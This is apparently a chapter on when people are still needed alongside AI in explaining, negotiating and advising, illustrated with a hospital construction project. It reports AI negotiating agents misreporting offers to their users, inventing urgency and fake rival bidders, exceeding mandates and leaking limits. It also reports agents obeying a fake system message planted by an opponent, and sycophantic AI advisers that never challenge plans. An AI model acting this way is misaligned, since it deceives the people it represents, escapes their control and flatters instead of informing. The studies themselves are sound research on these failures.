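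Agreement between two sources can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. People followed the AI more when they could see that the photographs and specifications had led to the same assessment, although the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two agreed. The hospital's director could make the same mistake if the schedule and the site reports both pointed to an on-time handover, since the contractor may have supplied the figures for both.

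The director should ask the AI for evidence and alternatives before asking it to elaborate. Checking the delivery log or calling the supplier can reveal an error that a longer explanation would only repeat.

### Explaining a tool so that people use it

Organisations also explain AI to persuade their staff to use it. In FM magazine's *Mitigating algorithm aversion for internal investment decisions*, Gubini and Marsula describe an experiment in which participants acted as managers. Some chose one of three machines to buy, and others chose one of three candidates to hire, using comparable criteria. They could pay a small cost for an algorithm's advice.

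Without an explanation, about 50% asked for advice on the machine and only about 20% on the candidate. An explanation had no real effect on requests for advice about the machine, but it raised requests about the candidate to nearly the same level. Gubini and Marsula attribute the original gap to the emotions involved in decisions about people, which they say make staff more reluctant to rely on an algorithm.

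The "explanation" was a list of five general benefits of using the algorithm. A more technical description also increased use of the algorithm, but by less. Neither included information on whether the advice about a particular candidate was right, and the experiment measured requests for advice, not the quality of the final decisions. Managers therefore cannot treat higher use as proof of better hiring decisions.

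### How to explain a recommendation to other people

A good explanation starts with what the listener has to decide. The board must decide whether to spend £200,000, the chief surgeon when to close the old ward, and the residents whether to object. The surgeon has little use for the cost comparison but needs to know the likely range of handover dates. If the director sends everyone the same AI-written summary, each of them has to search it for the part they need.

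The director then has to give reasons in a form the listener can check. Fok and Weld draw on research into how one member of a group persuades the others of a correct answer. The group needs a shared way of reasoning and enough information, the others must be able to recognise a correct solution, and the person who has it needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. For the board, the reasons could fit on a single page with the delivery dates, the expected loss and a list of what the loss includes. No one can demonstrate how much the residents' sleep matters, so the director should present that as a choice about values.

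An explanation should include the uncertainties that could change the decision. The director might say that about three in ten projects with this forecast finish late, that faster work is worth its cost only if the risk is above 20%, and that the £1 million estimate is less certain than either figure. A full list of doubts can be hard to use. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, one participant who read the AI's reasons for uncertainty found some of them "very contradictory and confused".

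Listeners' questions also test the recommendation, and sometimes the best response is to change it. If a board member asks about temporary wards, the director has to see that such wards would reverse the recommendation. Someone who has only learnt the AI's argument can repeat it but may not notice that it no longer holds.

Finally, the director takes responsibility for the reasons as well as the decision. This means saying "I recommend" instead of "the system recommends", naming the assumptions they have checked and those still open, and agreeing with the board when to return if any assumption turns out to be false.

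### Do language models explain better than people?

Cohen and colleagues also tested explanations written by experts. People who read them scored 55.5% on the LSAT questions, compared with 72.5% for those who read GPT-5's. But the experts were at a disadvantage because their explanations came from the earlier study by Bansal and colleagues. For that study, one of the researchers had cut explanations from a test-preparation book to two sentences at most and invented supporting arguments for the wrong options. Cohen and colleagues did not compare GPT-5 with a good teacher who could answer questions.

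People also like explanations by language models, though not always for good reasons. A text can seem to explain how a model reached its answer when it doesn't. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards, but for only 56.5% of the reasoning traces from the model that had produced the answer.

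Quality is therefore a weak reason to have people write explanations. A current model can probably draft a clearer page for the board than most project directors can. It can also prepare versions for the surgeon and the residents in seconds and answer many follow-up questions.

A stronger reason for the director to do the explaining is that the director may have information the AI lacks, such as that one board member still resents an earlier overspend, or that the residents care more about lorries than drilling. People also still need to check the AI's reasons, since a fluent explanation can rest on an out-of-date delivery log. An AI can search the log for inconsistencies, but someone may have to visit the supplier to find out whether the ventilation units exist.

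### Legal rights and responsibility for the reasons

The law sometimes entitles people to an explanation. Fok and Weld mention the "right to explanation" associated with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. This right concerns automated decisions that significantly affect a person, for example legally or financially.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make on the basis of an AI system's output. It applies to most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, the organisation using the system must clearly explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. A description of the model is not enough, but the organisation does not have to disclose every calculation.

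Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, so organisations should check the text currently in force. The hospital's forecast concerns a building, so it would probably fall outside both laws. If the contractor rejected a job applicant because software had ranked them low, Article 86 could apply.

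Many people expect someone to answer for a decision even where no such law applies. For *The Ethical Compass of the Machine*, Azie and Meng (2025) interviewed 12 people, including five project managers, about AI in construction. All of them wanted human oversight of ethically sensitive decisions, and a compliance officer refused to let a machine decide safety matters on its own. One project manager would believe an AI's advice only "if I understand how it got there". Twelve interviews cannot show how common these views are, or whether human oversight improves decisions.

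Azie and Meng also scored the advice that language models gave on ethical dilemmas in construction. They gave ChatGPT 4.40 out of 5 for accountability, yet concluded that models are deficient in it. These findings are easier to reconcile if the score measures how well a model writes about responsibility. Even a model that names the right person to consult cannot lose a professional licence or appear before the board a year later to explain what went wrong.

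Authority is the most lasting reason to have a person give the explanation, provided listeners ask questions. A director who can only pass those questions to the software adds little to the answer.

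## Negotiation: interests, mandates and agreements

A good explanation may be enough for the hospital's board, but the contractor has its own interests and will want something in return for changing its plans.

### Creating value and dividing it

Suppose the contractor could hand over one ward a month before the rest of the extension. Early use of the ward is worth £300,000 to the hospital, and finishing it first would cost the contractor an extra £100,000. The change would therefore create £200,000 of value, and the hospital's payment to the contractor would determine how they divide it. Any payment between £100,000 and £300,000 would leave both sides better off. At £120,000 the hospital would gain £180,000 and the contractor £20,000, and at £280,000 it would be the other way round.

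To find this trade, the hospital has to reveal that it could use one ward on its own, and the contractor has to reveal that it could finish that ward first. Neither has to give its figure, and both have a reason not to. For example, a contractor who knows the ward is worth £300,000 to the hospital can hold out for £290,000. But bluffing can destroy the deal. If the hospital claims it can pay no more than £150,000 and the contractor claims to need at least £180,000, they will not agree, and they will lose the £200,000.

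Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, describe the general problem that both sides share the gains from openness, but whoever discloses something bears the risk alone. Better calculation cannot fully solve this problem. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, cite a result from economic theory showing that when each side's values are private, no bargaining procedure can guarantee both that every worthwhile trade happens and that honesty is each side's best strategy.

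People also miss gains when their interests do not conflict. Yang and Nyarko cite an analysis of 32 studies in which about one in five agreements left out something both sides wanted.

### What AI negotiators can already do

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which AI agents traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell, their prices and their preferred negotiating style. The agents then bargained without consulting the employees again. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

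Anthropic ran three more versions of the market only for comparison. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, which are large differences given the median price of $12. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) similarly found that people with weaker agents lost money to those with stronger ones.

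The employees did not seem to notice the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. A hospital that judges its agent by whether the deals feel fair could therefore keep losing money. It needs an outside comparison, such as the prices in similar contracts.

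Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. Buyers who gave it paid no less. These were small sales between colleagues, so tone may matter more when the stakes are higher.

It did seem to matter in a competition described in MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). People from over 40 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then met in more than 180,000 negotiations. The researchers examined warmth and dominance, two traits that a negotiator can have at the same time. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) defines warmth as how much a negotiator attends to the other side and the relationship, and dominance as how much a negotiator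 pushes their own interests.

Warm agents generally did better. Dominant agents claimed more for themselves when they reached a deal, but created less value with the other side. Opponents often walked away from an agent told to use "ruthless tactics". Another agent was told to build rapport like a therapist, then use what it learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. It did well at both creating and claiming value. The competition does not prove that warmth caused the better results, since people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways.

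Of these studies, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) is the closest to ordinary purchasing. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents over the quantity and price of a supply contract, in which only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The agents agreed in 98.9% of cases and achieved 95.4% of the greatest possible joint profit, before counting the cost of delay. However, they took about three rounds, while theory predicts 1.25.

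The weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for weaker models, so even this check does not need a person. The split of the joint profit also varied with the AI's supplier. When two copies of the same model bargained, the buyer took an average of 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's.

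### Should a person take part in every exchange?

The strongest evidence against this comes from an experiment by Zhu and colleagues that compared an AI advisor, coach and delegate. The 243 participants played a trading game in 81 groups of three. Each player starts with chips of several colours. Green chips are worth the same to everyone, but each player has a private value for every other colour. Someone who values a blue chip at 20 cents can sell it to someone who values it at 90 cents, and both gain at any price in between. Players take turns proposing a swap, which the other two accept or reject, and the game ends after nine turns.

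Each group played one game with each kind of AI, and players chose on every turn whether to use it. Afterwards, 44% said they would prefer the advisor in future and 19% the delegate. Yet the delegate appeared to raise the groups' joint gain, while the advisor and the coach made no clear difference. Groups with access to the delegate achieved about 62% of the maximum possible, compared with 54% for people who had played without AI in an earlier study. The p-value was 0.033 but rose to 0.10 after a correction for testing three kinds of AI, so the result is only suggestive.

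Zhu and colleagues blame a "human filter". In the advisor games, people asked the AI for a proposal just over half the time and changed 29% of the proposals they received, more often to shrink the trade than to enlarge it. In the coach games, only 31% changed their offer after reading the feedback. This looks like under-reliance, where people reject or change AI output that was better than their own.

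However, their figures suggest that the edits themselves did little harm. The table shows the average joint gain per accepted trade, in the game's money.

| | Trades proposed with AI | Trades proposed without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor games | 3.20 | 2.68 |
| Coach games | 2.90 | 2.75 |
| Delegate games | 3.29 | 3.11 |

The advisor's proposals, after any edits, created almost as much value as the delegate's. Most of the gap between the two kinds of game came from trades that people proposed on their own, so editing cannot explain it. Zhu and colleagues think the delegate's offers may have improved the trades available to everyone. They also accept that skilled players may have chosen to make their own trades when the only alternative was to give up control.

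The time limit may have put the advisor and the coach at a further disadvantage. Players had 60 seconds for each turn and the AI took over ten seconds to respond, so people who wanted to read its advice had to hurry, while the delegate acted without advising them first.

### Is a chip game like a project contract?

The game shares some important features with a contract negotiation. Each side has private values, nobody can gain without someone else's consent, and each trade changes which trades are possible next. But the two differ in the parts of negotiation where people might be most useful.

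| | Chip game | Hospital contract |
|---|---|---|
| Interests | Each player receives a value for every colour | The director has to learn them from surgeons, finance staff and others |
| Possible terms | Numbers of chips | Anything the parties can think of, such as handing over one ward first |
| Communication | Proposals, without free conversation | Meetings, letters and telephone calls |
| Duration | Nine turns with strangers | Months or years with the same firm |
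| Performance | The software swaps the chips at once | People do the work later, and may do it late or badly |
| Authority | Each player decides alone | The board has to approve some changes |

The game most resembles routine exchanges within a project, such as two subcontractors swapping crane hours when each knows what an hour is worth. Delegating those exchanges to AI seems reasonable. The early ward is different because at first nobody has listed it as something to trade. Zhu and colleagues also hid the use of AI from the other players, and a contractor who knew an AI agent was making the offers might respond more cautiously.

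An experiment with newer models gives a reason to keep someone involved. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations between AI agents across seven games. In some, one agent could consult its user, who was simulated by another AI. In others, the agent had only a written description of the same user's preferences. The side with a user earned 13.7% more on average. Consulting the user only at the start raised earnings by 7.0%. A user who only sent replies such as "I'll leave it to you" made no difference.

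The agent without a user already had the preferences in writing, so the benefit did not come from extra information. Agents with a user tended to make more demanding opening offers, which may explain part of the benefit.

These findings are compatible with those of Zhu and colleagues, who measured the whole group's gain, whereas Pan and colleagues measured one side's gain, which could come at the other's expense. In one of their games, two players split $100, so one player's gain is the other's loss. In two games where both sides could benefit by trading items they valued differently, having a user to consult made no significant difference. Consultation therefore seems to help an agent claim value more than create it. Because the users were simulated, the results also cannot show how much a skilled human negotiator would add.

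### An AI that both sides confide in

An AI can work for both sides in a negotiation. Yang and Nyarko tested this with 344 people, who negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. For some pairs, after they had made a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side in private and then proposed a revised agreement that took effect only if both accepted.

Both sides accepted the AI's proposal in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87%. People in this group rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 among those who kept their original deal. The AI left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 proposals. It added other terms to all of them, such as a closing date, a payment method or a rule about who would handle the transfer. Only 12 of the 75 original agreements went beyond price.

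The timing makes it easier to be honest. A buyer who urgently needs the domain for a product launch will hide the deadline while the price is still under negotiation, because the seller could use it to ask for more. Once the price is fixed, the buyer can mention the deadline, and the seller may turn out to want a quick sale too. If either side dislikes the new proposal, it can keep the first deal.

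The study probably overstates the benefit somewhat. The other group had no comparable conversation after its deal, so some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention or from hearing that the new offer was good for both sides. Participants also did not have to live with the added terms.

The early ward would be a harder case. The contractor would not finish it first without a payment, so part of the price would still be undecided when the AI asked its questions. If the AI promised to split the gain equally, it would propose a payment of £200,000 based on honest figures. If the hospital claimed that the ward was worth only £220,000, the AI would propose £160,000, and the hospital would save £40,000. The contractor would have a similar reason to exaggerate its costs. A confidential intermediary keeps each side's figures from the other, but either side can still give it false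 ones.

Even so, it is hard to justify keeping a human negotiator just to compute trades or draft terms. AI does both well, and most people in this experiment wrote almost no terms of their own.

### Learning what one's own side wants

One of the agents in Project Deal bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Its short interview with him had evidently not covered what he owned, and it could not ask him later. This is only an anecdote, but an agent could easily make the same mistake in a hospital. It might not have been told that the surgeons want the ward early only if drilling next door has stopped, or that the finance director knows this year's budget cannot cover the payment.

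As with judgement, people remain necessary in negotiation mainly because of what the staff know. Yang and Nyarko's intermediary learned some of its participants' interests by asking, such as their views on public recognition for the sale. But those participants had written instructions describing their interests and could copy from them into the chat. The hospital's staff have no such instructions and may not have thought about the early ward at all.

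The director also has to settle disagreements within the hospital before it can negotiate as one party. If the surgeons want the ward as soon as possible and the nurses want time to train in it first, someone with authority over both groups has to decide how much early handover is worth to the hospital. None of these experiments tested negotiation between people on the same side.

### Setting a mandate and protecting it

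A mandate sets out what a negotiator may agree to without asking. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) gave AI agents mandates with two thresholds. An agent could accept terms that met the first, had to ask before accepting terms between the two, and could never go beyond the second. For the early ward, the board could let its negotiator agree to any payment up to £180,000, require approval between £180,000 and £250,000, and forbid anything higher. The upper limit is below £300,000 because that figure is an estimate.

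Liang and Xu found that one line of an agent's instructions could matter more than the model. They told each agent how patient to be by specifying the rate at which profit shrank with each round of bargaining. Among the factors the experiment varied, this rate accounted for 90% of the variation in how agents divided the profit. A company can give its agent a rate that differs from the company's true cost of delay, and Liang and Xu argue that it should choose the rate strategically.

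That advice may be hard to apply to the hospital. In the experiment, each agent had information about the other's stated patience and no reason to doubt it. The contractor knows when the surgical staff must leave their old ward, so it may not believe an agent that acts as if the hospital could wait. The best setting also depended on the model and whether it was buying or selling.

These results show that mandates matter, but not that people write better ones than AI would. A model could test thousands of mandates in simulated negotiations before recommending one. The board still has to approve it, because the mandate commits public money and determines how much risk the hospital takes.

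Deciding what to disclose is harder to hand over, at least to weaker models. Liu tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on tasks such as refund disputes and private sales. Depending on the model, they revealed their user's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. In 48% of all agreements, the model accepted terms beyond that limit, took a step without the required approval, or disclosed something confidential. When the user tightened the limit partway through, 13% of later agreements met the old limit but not the new one.

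Liu also measured how much a negotiating agent loses by revealing its limit in a single sentence. A simple rule-based agent normally captured about 70% of the available gain. When it stated its limit, its share fell to zero, because the programmed opponent then offered exactly that amount and refused to move. Real opponents are often less ruthless, as Liu notes, so this is close to a worst case.

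Some opponents will try to trick the agent into disclosing its limit. One successful entry in the competition that MIT Sloan describes sent its opponents a fake system message asking them to list their offers from first to final, with a promise that the answers would stay hidden. Liu found that models followed instructions planted in the other side's messages in 5% to 57% of cases. A software check on one model stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements but did not prevent disclosure, because it did not read the messages.

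Liu did not test the leading commercial models and ran most of the tested models with reasoning switched off. Stronger models may protect confidential information much better, so these results are not a secure reason to rely on people instead. For now, a director could withhold the hospital's true limit from the agent and handle any final concession personally, though this would slow the negotiation.

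### Making commitments and working together for years

A promise to pay for the early ward is useful to the contractor only if the hospital is bound to keep it. The contractor may start rearranging its work weeks before it receives any money, so it will want to know who made the promise and whether they had the authority to. An organisation can authorise software to accept offers within a mandate, as Anthropic's employees did. Somebody with authority has to agree to anything beyond that mandate, however good the deal is.

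Whoever signs also needs to read the actual offer. Pan and colleagues found that in 14.3% of games, agents misreported the negotiation to their own user, claimed actions they had not taken, or invented urgency to pressure the user. In one case, an agent reported an offer of $52 when the other side had offered $48. A second program could do much of this checking by comparing the agent's report with the record. A director who approves the agent's summary without such a comparison may commit the hospital to terms that the contractor never offered.

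There is less evidence about relationships that last for years. Vaccaro and Curhan cite research in which people who felt better about one negotiation achieved better economic results in the next. They also cite a study in which that satisfaction led to excessive pride and worse results later. They list the long-term effects of warmth and dominance as an open question that experiments with AI agents could help answer. None of the experiments described here has followed the same two parties through a project. AI may also be good at handling long relationships, since it does not get tired or lose its temper.

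An agent may damage the relationship to win a slightly better price. Pan and colleagues found that when a user was present, agents became about twice as likely to mislead or improperly pressure the other side, for instance by threatening to turn to buyers who did not exist. This did not improve their results even within the game. The hospital will need the contractor's cooperation for at least six more months, and a site manager who has caught the hospital's agent inventing a rival bidder may be slower to telephone the director when the ventilation units are late.

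## Advice: weighing it and giving it

The hospital's project director takes advice from an AI and gives advice to the board, which are different skills. Using advice mostly means deciding how far to trust a recommendation, while giving it starts with finding out what the other person needs to decide.

Advice is a recommendation that the recipient is free to reject. "The ventilation units are three weeks late" is information, because it leaves open what to do. "Start night work on Monday" is advice if it comes from a consultant but an instruction if it comes from the board. In delegation, a director hands over the decision itself, for example by letting an agent bargain within a mandate. An AI's advice starts to work like an instruction if staff have to justify rejecting it but not accepting it.

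### How much weight should advice get?

Psychologists study the use of advice with the judge-advisor experiment. A participant, the judge, makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final one. The weight on advice measures how far the judge moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a manager expects a 10-week delay, an AI estimates 20 weeks, and the manager settles on 14. The weight the manager gave the AI's advice is (14 − 10) / (20 − 10), or 0.4. It would be 0 if the manager had ignored the AI and 1 if the manager had adopted its estimate.

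Whether 0.4 is a good weight depends partly on who is usually more accurate. If both estimates are right on average and their errors are independent, the best weight for the AI's estimate is a² / (a² + b²), where a is the typical size of the manager's errors and b that of the AI's. A manager who is typically wrong by 6 weeks should give an AI that is typically wrong by 3 weeks a weight of 36/45, or 0.8, and settle on 18 weeks. If the error sizes are swapped, the best weight is 0.2 and the answer is 12 weeks.

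The manager's and the AI's errors are often not independent, since both may have read the same site reports. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the best weight on the AI's estimate in the first case rises from 0.8 to 1, so the manager's own estimate adds nothing useful.

Sometimes any compromise between two estimates is a mistake. The delay might be about 10 weeks if the inspector accepts the ventilation and about 20 if the supplier has to replace it. An estimate of 14 weeks fits neither case, so the manager would do better to call the inspector.

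### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

People sometimes give algorithms too little weight. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had seen an algorithm make forecasts were especially reluctant to use it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. Participants lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

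*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found in six experiments that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. They did this when estimating numbers from a picture and when predicting the popularity of songs.

These results conflict less than their names suggest. People's willingness to rely on an algorithm depends heavily on whether they have seen it fail and what they compare it with. The preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate instead of another person's. Professionals who made forecasts regularly also gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

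People may seem averse to algorithms partly because they have to give up their own forecasts. In *Not So Averse After All*, Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025) asked practitioners to form a judgement using two ready-made forecasts. With no earlier forecast of their own to defend, the practitioners showed very little aversion to algorithms. But they were slower to notice a better record when it belonged to an algorithm than when it belonged to a person.

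The director may have both problems. Spending a week on an estimate makes it harder to abandon, and a good record does not guarantee that the director will notice how good the AI is. Still, the director has reason to write down an estimate before looking at the AI's, because one made afterwards is unlikely to be independent.

### Can people recognise a poor adviser?

Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2024) tested this in *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it* with 288 students at Osaka University. Each student saw a year of a company's share prices, forecast the price 30 days later, saw an algorithm's forecast and then gave a final forecast. Some students had a good algorithm, with an average error of about 4.9%, and others had a poor one, at about 18.4%. All of them were told their algorithm's average error. In practice rounds, the students' own average error was about 8%, but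 some groups had no practice and so did not know how accurate their own forecasts were.

The table shows the average weight on the algorithm's forecast when students could enter any final number.

| What students knew | Good algorithm | Poor algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's average error | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Also their own results in practice | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Also the algorithm's results in practice | 0.48 | 0.17 |

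Without practice, students gave the two algorithms almost the same weight, because an error of 18.4% means little to someone who doesn't know their own error. Practice made them much warier of the poor algorithm, but even then they would have done better to ignore it.

This is slightly surprising, because the formula above gives a best weight of about 0.16 for errors of 8% and 18.4%, close to the students' average of 0.17. The formula's assumptions may not have held, for example because the algorithm's forecasts were consistently too high or too low. The average could also hide a few students who copied the algorithm completely. So people may be using advice badly even when their average weight looks sensible.

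A language model can also argue for its advice. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five questions on subjects such as physics and probability with an AI. The researchers told it to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-right AI 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the always-right AI 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%, but this difference was not reliable.

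These questions were hard to check by thinking alone. In a pilot, students answered only 47% of the two-option questions correctly. An AI that is always wrong is also unrealistic. But the experiment suggests that a long conversation with an adviser is a poor substitute for knowing how its past advice turned out.

The director will find out only once whether the hospital's handover was late, and by then the forecast is useless. Smaller predictions can be checked sooner. If the AI and the site manager each predict which of the next 20 deliveries will arrive on time, the director will have some evidence within weeks about whose delivery predictions to trust, though not about who is better at predicting an inspector's decision.

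### AI advice for business owners in Kenya

Most advice at work suggests an action, and its value depends on which suggestions people adopt. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 field experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. The researchers gave a random half access to an adviser built on GPT-4, which they could message through WhatsApp. The other half received links to ordinary business training guides, which earlier research suggested would have almost no effect. The researchers then tracked revenue and profit in four surveys.

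On average, the AI had no statistically significant effect. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that owners whose businesses had been below the median did nearly 10% worse because of the AI, while those above it may have done over 15% better.

The harm to weaker businesses is better established than the benefit to stronger ones. After correcting for multiple tests, Otis and colleagues report p-values of 0.02 for the harm, 0.09 for the benefit and 0.02 for the difference between the two groups.

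The messages do not support the explanation that the stronger owners asked better questions. Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, averaging just under 24 suggestions per owner. A program trained to tell the groups apart from their questions did no better than guessing.

The groups seem to have used the advice differently. In the weaker group, owners with the AI were about 12 percentage points more likely than those without it to mention discounts or advertising among their recent changes. Owners of stronger businesses more often described changes that suited their own situation. One rented out gaming accessories in an internet café, and another found a different power source for blackouts.

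Selection alone could produce results like these. If half of an AI's suggestions would raise profit by 10% and the other half would lower it by 10%, an owner who picks at random gains nothing on average. One who picks a good suggestion 80% of the time gains 6% on average, and one who picks a bad suggestion 80% of the time loses 6%.

However, the experiment randomised access to the AI, not which suggestions owners adopted. Struggling businesses may also be less able to survive a failed discount, so the same choice may hurt them more. An earlier version of the paper, summarised by Innovation Growth Lab, gave another explanation, which was that weaker owners had asked for help with harder tasks. The later text analysis is more detailed but still exploratory.

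This is the reverse of the call-centre result, where novices gained most. The call-centre AI suggested replies to a customer's specific problem, whereas the Kenyan owners had to decide which problem to work on and which of two dozen ideas suited their business. A warning was evidently not enough, since the researchers had told the owners that the AI could be wrong and that they should think carefully about what to implement.

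A newer model might give better advice or ask for more details first, but no one seems to have completed a replication with one yet. In June, Anderson et al. (2026) registered a trial with entrepreneurs in Kampala, *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*. A related trial in Tanzania, *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed*, is due to run until the end of 2026.

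### Advising a client

One conversation from the Kenyan trial shows what the AI's advice lacked. A milk seller raised prices after a supplier did, lost customers, and asked the AI how to make them understand. It suggested five strategies, including loyalty points and smaller quantities. The seller later tried its suggestion of adding other dairy products. When the seller reported that there was no reliable supplier and that customers did not like the products, the AI made more suggestions.

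Otis and colleagues instructed the AI to learn about each business before advising. Yet in its first six answers to the milk seller, it never asked what the milk cost, how many customers had left or where they now bought their milk. If the customers had gone to a cheaper rival, explaining the price rise would hardly have helped.

A good adviser finds out what the client needs to know, which may differ from what the client asks. The hospital's board may ask whether the extension will be handed over on time, but need to know when the first operation can take place. An on-time handover would not help if the building then failed its inspection. The director can find out what the board needs by asking what it plans to do with the answer.

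The adviser may then have to challenge what the client wants. A board that has publicly promised an opening date may hope to hear that the date is safe. The director should say that it is not, and that the surgical staff need a plan for staying in their old ward. In an opinion article for the Association for Project Management, *How to be a data influencer and close the AI trust deficit*, Dacre (2026) adds that an adviser should know when to say that a decision needs better data first.

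The client must also be able to carry out the advice. If faster work must start within four weeks but the board does not meet for six, recommending it is pointless unless the director can arrange an earlier vote. Dacre makes a similar point about information that dashboards leave out. A dashboard may show that a team has completed 87% of the work planned so far, but not that the team is exhausted. A recommendation to catch up by working weekends would then seem sensible based on the dashboard but fail in practice.

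Finally, the adviser has to take responsibility for the recommendation, which is hardest when sound advice turns out badly. If temporary wards are available, for example, the director should advise against paying for faster work, but the extension may still be late. To avoid blame, a director may recommend spending the money anyway, which costs the hospital £50,000 more than the risk is worth.

AI can help with all of this except the last part. A model can suggest questions to ask the board, argue against a draft recommendation and check whether the dates are feasible. A director who wants this help should ask for it explicitly, because AI advisers tend to agree.

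### Flattery

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) compared how sycophantic people and AI are. Participants decided how to split a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided without discussing it.

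The AI affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Only 3% of human advisers openly challenged the plan, and the AI never did.

The AI's advice also depended on the conversation. When the researchers put the decision to the model directly, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it advised people, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 average for human advisers.

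Some of that change may have been reasonable. A good adviser takes the client's circumstances into account, and advice to give everything away is of little use to someone who needs the money. An adviser who changes a conclusion about the facts to suit the client's hopes is flattering the client. The experiment cannot distinguish flattery from reasonable adjustment, because the donation question had no correct answer. The delivery date of a ventilation unit is a matter of fact, so changing the forecast to please the board would be flattery.

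Flattery can make an AI's second opinion worthless without changing the weight on advice. Suppose the manager mentions the 10-week estimate before asking for the AI's view, and the AI answers 12 weeks instead of 20. If the manager still gives the advice a weight of 0.4, the final estimate is 10.8 weeks instead of 14, and the manager probably feels more confident in it. It is safer to give the AI the evidence without the estimate, or to ask it in separate conversations to argue for a short delay and for a long one.

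People may not object to being flattered. In the donation experiment, participants rated advisers of both kinds as less manipulative when the advisers seemed more agreeable. Of the strategies Jones and colleagues examined, flattery was the most closely associated with successful persuasion.

### Do clients prefer a person?

Human advisers have fared worse than AI in recent experiments. Participants in Maier and colleagues' study rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. In the final experiment by Jones and colleagues, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human ones 65%. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) reports that experts ranked language models' advice on well-being above the most popular Reddit replies, including for warmth.

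The human advisers in these comparisons were mostly amateurs, though. Maier and colleagues recruited theirs from an online panel. These advisers wrote an average of 65 words per conversation, compared with the AI's 525, and over a third of the people they advised did not believe they were talking to a human. None of the three studies included a professional who knew the client, had a reputation to protect and would still be working with the client if the advice failed.

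Higher ratings did not mean more influence either. Donations averaged £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were not statistically significant. Maier and colleagues also cite a study of economic games in which people preferred human advice and behaved more generously after it. The preference for human advice probably depends on the decision and on who the human is, so an adviser should not assume that clients will want a person simply because they are human.

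Performance is therefore a weak reason to keep a human adviser. A current model can produce more options than most consultants, and clients may well prefer its manner. The case for human skill in using advice is stronger, since the weaker Kenyan owners apparently lost money by choosing badly from the same kind of list that helped others. But their problem may have been a lack of information about which ideas suited their business, and an AI with access to their accounts could supply some of that. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), the researchers suggest giving the AI more of this context.

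Clients have a better reason to overrule the AI when they know something they have not written down. The director may know that the board has made a promise or that the site team cannot work another weekend. People can also check advice against what they know of the situation, but the experiments suggest they do this poorly unless they find out how earlier advice turned out. A director who has never compared the AI's forecasts with the results has little basis for overruling it or for assuring the board that it is right.

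Authority matters because the board needs someone who can answer for the advice. The board can question the director about a bad recommendation and replace a director who keeps making them. It can replace an AI too, but someone has to keep track of the AI's advice and tell the board when it has been bad.

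## Coordination: dividing work, checking it and leading teams

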